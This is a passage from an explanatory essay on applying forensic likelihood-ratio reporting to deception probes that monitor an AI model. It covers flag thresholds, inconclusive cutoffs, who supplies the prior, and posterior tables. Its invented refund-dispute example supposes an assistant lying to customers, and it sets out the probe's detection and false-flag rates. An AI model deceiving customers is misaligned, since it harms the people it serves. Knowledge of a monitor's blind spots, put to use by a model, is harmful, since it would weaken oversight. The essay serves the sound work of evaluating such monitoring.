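The Forensic Science Regulator still allows categorical opinions in two situations. An expert can exclude something as the source of a trace, or classify a material when no other plausible explanation exists, such as when an unknown powder passes several independent tests for one drug. The expert has to present this as an opinion and state how uncertain it is. No deception probe comes close to ruling out every plausible innocent explanation.

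Routine monitoring does need yes-or-no decisions, because an operator can't send every statement to a human reviewer. But the decision is whether to look more closely, and the likelihood ratio (LR) can help set the threshold. Suppose a review costs $5 and an undetected lie costs the company $500. A review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lie is above 1%. If 1 statement in 1,000 is a lie, this requires an LR of about 10, which corresponds to a score of 2.26 in the two-curve example. The operator is entitled to choose this threshold because it depends on the operator's own costs and traffic.

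Adding a third category for uncertain results still requires a cutoff, which is hard to choose. Some DNA laboratories treat low LRs as inconclusive and set the cutoff at the highest LR that any known innocent person has produced. SWGDAM rejects this, partly because the cutoff depends on how many people the laboratory has tested. In its example, the highest LR was 85 with 10,000 innocent profiles and 34,000 with 100,000. The same LR of 5,000 would therefore be conclusive at a laboratory that had tested 10,000 profiles and inconclusive at one that had tested 100,000.

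Once a flag leads to an accusation against the assistant or its developer, the operator's threshold no longer matters. Whoever judges the accusation must weigh other evidence and different consequences of a mistake, so they need the likelihood ratio.

### Who supplies the prior

Under the ENFSI guideline, the court sets the prior. In the refund dispute, the equivalent of the court is an arbitrator, a regulator or whoever else has to decide the complaint. The investigator sees only part of the evidence and has no authority to judge the rest.

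*Over voor juristen (on)begrijpelijke rapportages door deskundigen* (Mackor and Prakken, 2026), a Dutch article on whether lawyers can understand expert reports, argues that this rule is too strict. Judges on Mackor and Prakken's courses have complained that they have to make up the prior. The article distinguishes the initial prior, where the reasoning starts, from the "ultimate" prior, which includes all the evidence except the expert's own. Only the court can assess the ultimate prior, but an expert with good statistics may be able to supply the initial one.

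Experts can often move the same fact between the likelihood ratio (LR) and the prior. In the Sally Clark case, an analyst can treat the two deaths as evidence, which gives a huge LR for murder and a tiny prior. Or the analyst can compare double murder with double cot death from the start, which gives an LR of 1 and puts the rarity of both in the prior. Both methods give the same answer, but a court that hears only the huge LR may be badly misled.

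The refund dispute allows the same choice. In the earlier invented example, the assistant made 100,000 statements in a month, of which 60 were lies and 1,940 were honest errors, and the probe flagged 73.2% of the lies and 30% of the errors. The investigator can treat the falsity of the sentence as part of the finding or as part of the background:

| Finding | Background | Prior odds of a lie | LR | Probability of a lie |
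|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence is false and flagged | It is one of the assistant's statements | 60 to 99,940 | 126 | 7.0% |
| The sentence is flagged | It is one of the assistant's false statements | 60 to 1,940 | 2.4 | 7.0% |

On ENFSI's scale, the top row gives "moderately strong" support for a lie and the bottom row gives "weak" support. Both descriptions are correct, but the bottom row suits the dispute better because neither side needs an expert to establish that the sentence was false. An investigator who reports the top row's ratio of 126 has to say that it already includes the sentence's falsity, or the arbitrator may count that fact twice.

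Marquis and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the expert reports the LR and shows what it would do to several different priors, without choosing among them. With three explanations, the investigator in the refund dispute could attach a table like this, using the flag rates from the sample report:

| Before the flag: lie, confusion, guess | After the flag: lie, confusion, guess |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 23%, 2%, 75% |
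| 10%, 80%, 10% | 51%, 28%, 21% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 68%, 5%, 28% |

The top two rows start with the same 10% probability of a lie but end at 23% and 51%, because the probe mistakes guesses for lies far more often than it mistakes confusions for them. The arbitrator therefore has to judge how likely each innocent explanation is, as well as how likely a lie is. (There is little evidence that such tables help lay readers. In one of the experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, a chart for converting priors into posteriors did nothing to reduce the prosecutor's fallacy.)

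The investigator may well have data relevant to the prior, such as how often the assistant gives the wrong limit when no sale is at stake. The report can include these data as a separate finding with their own counts. The arbitrator can then use them, or replace them with better figures, without recalculating the likelihood ratio.
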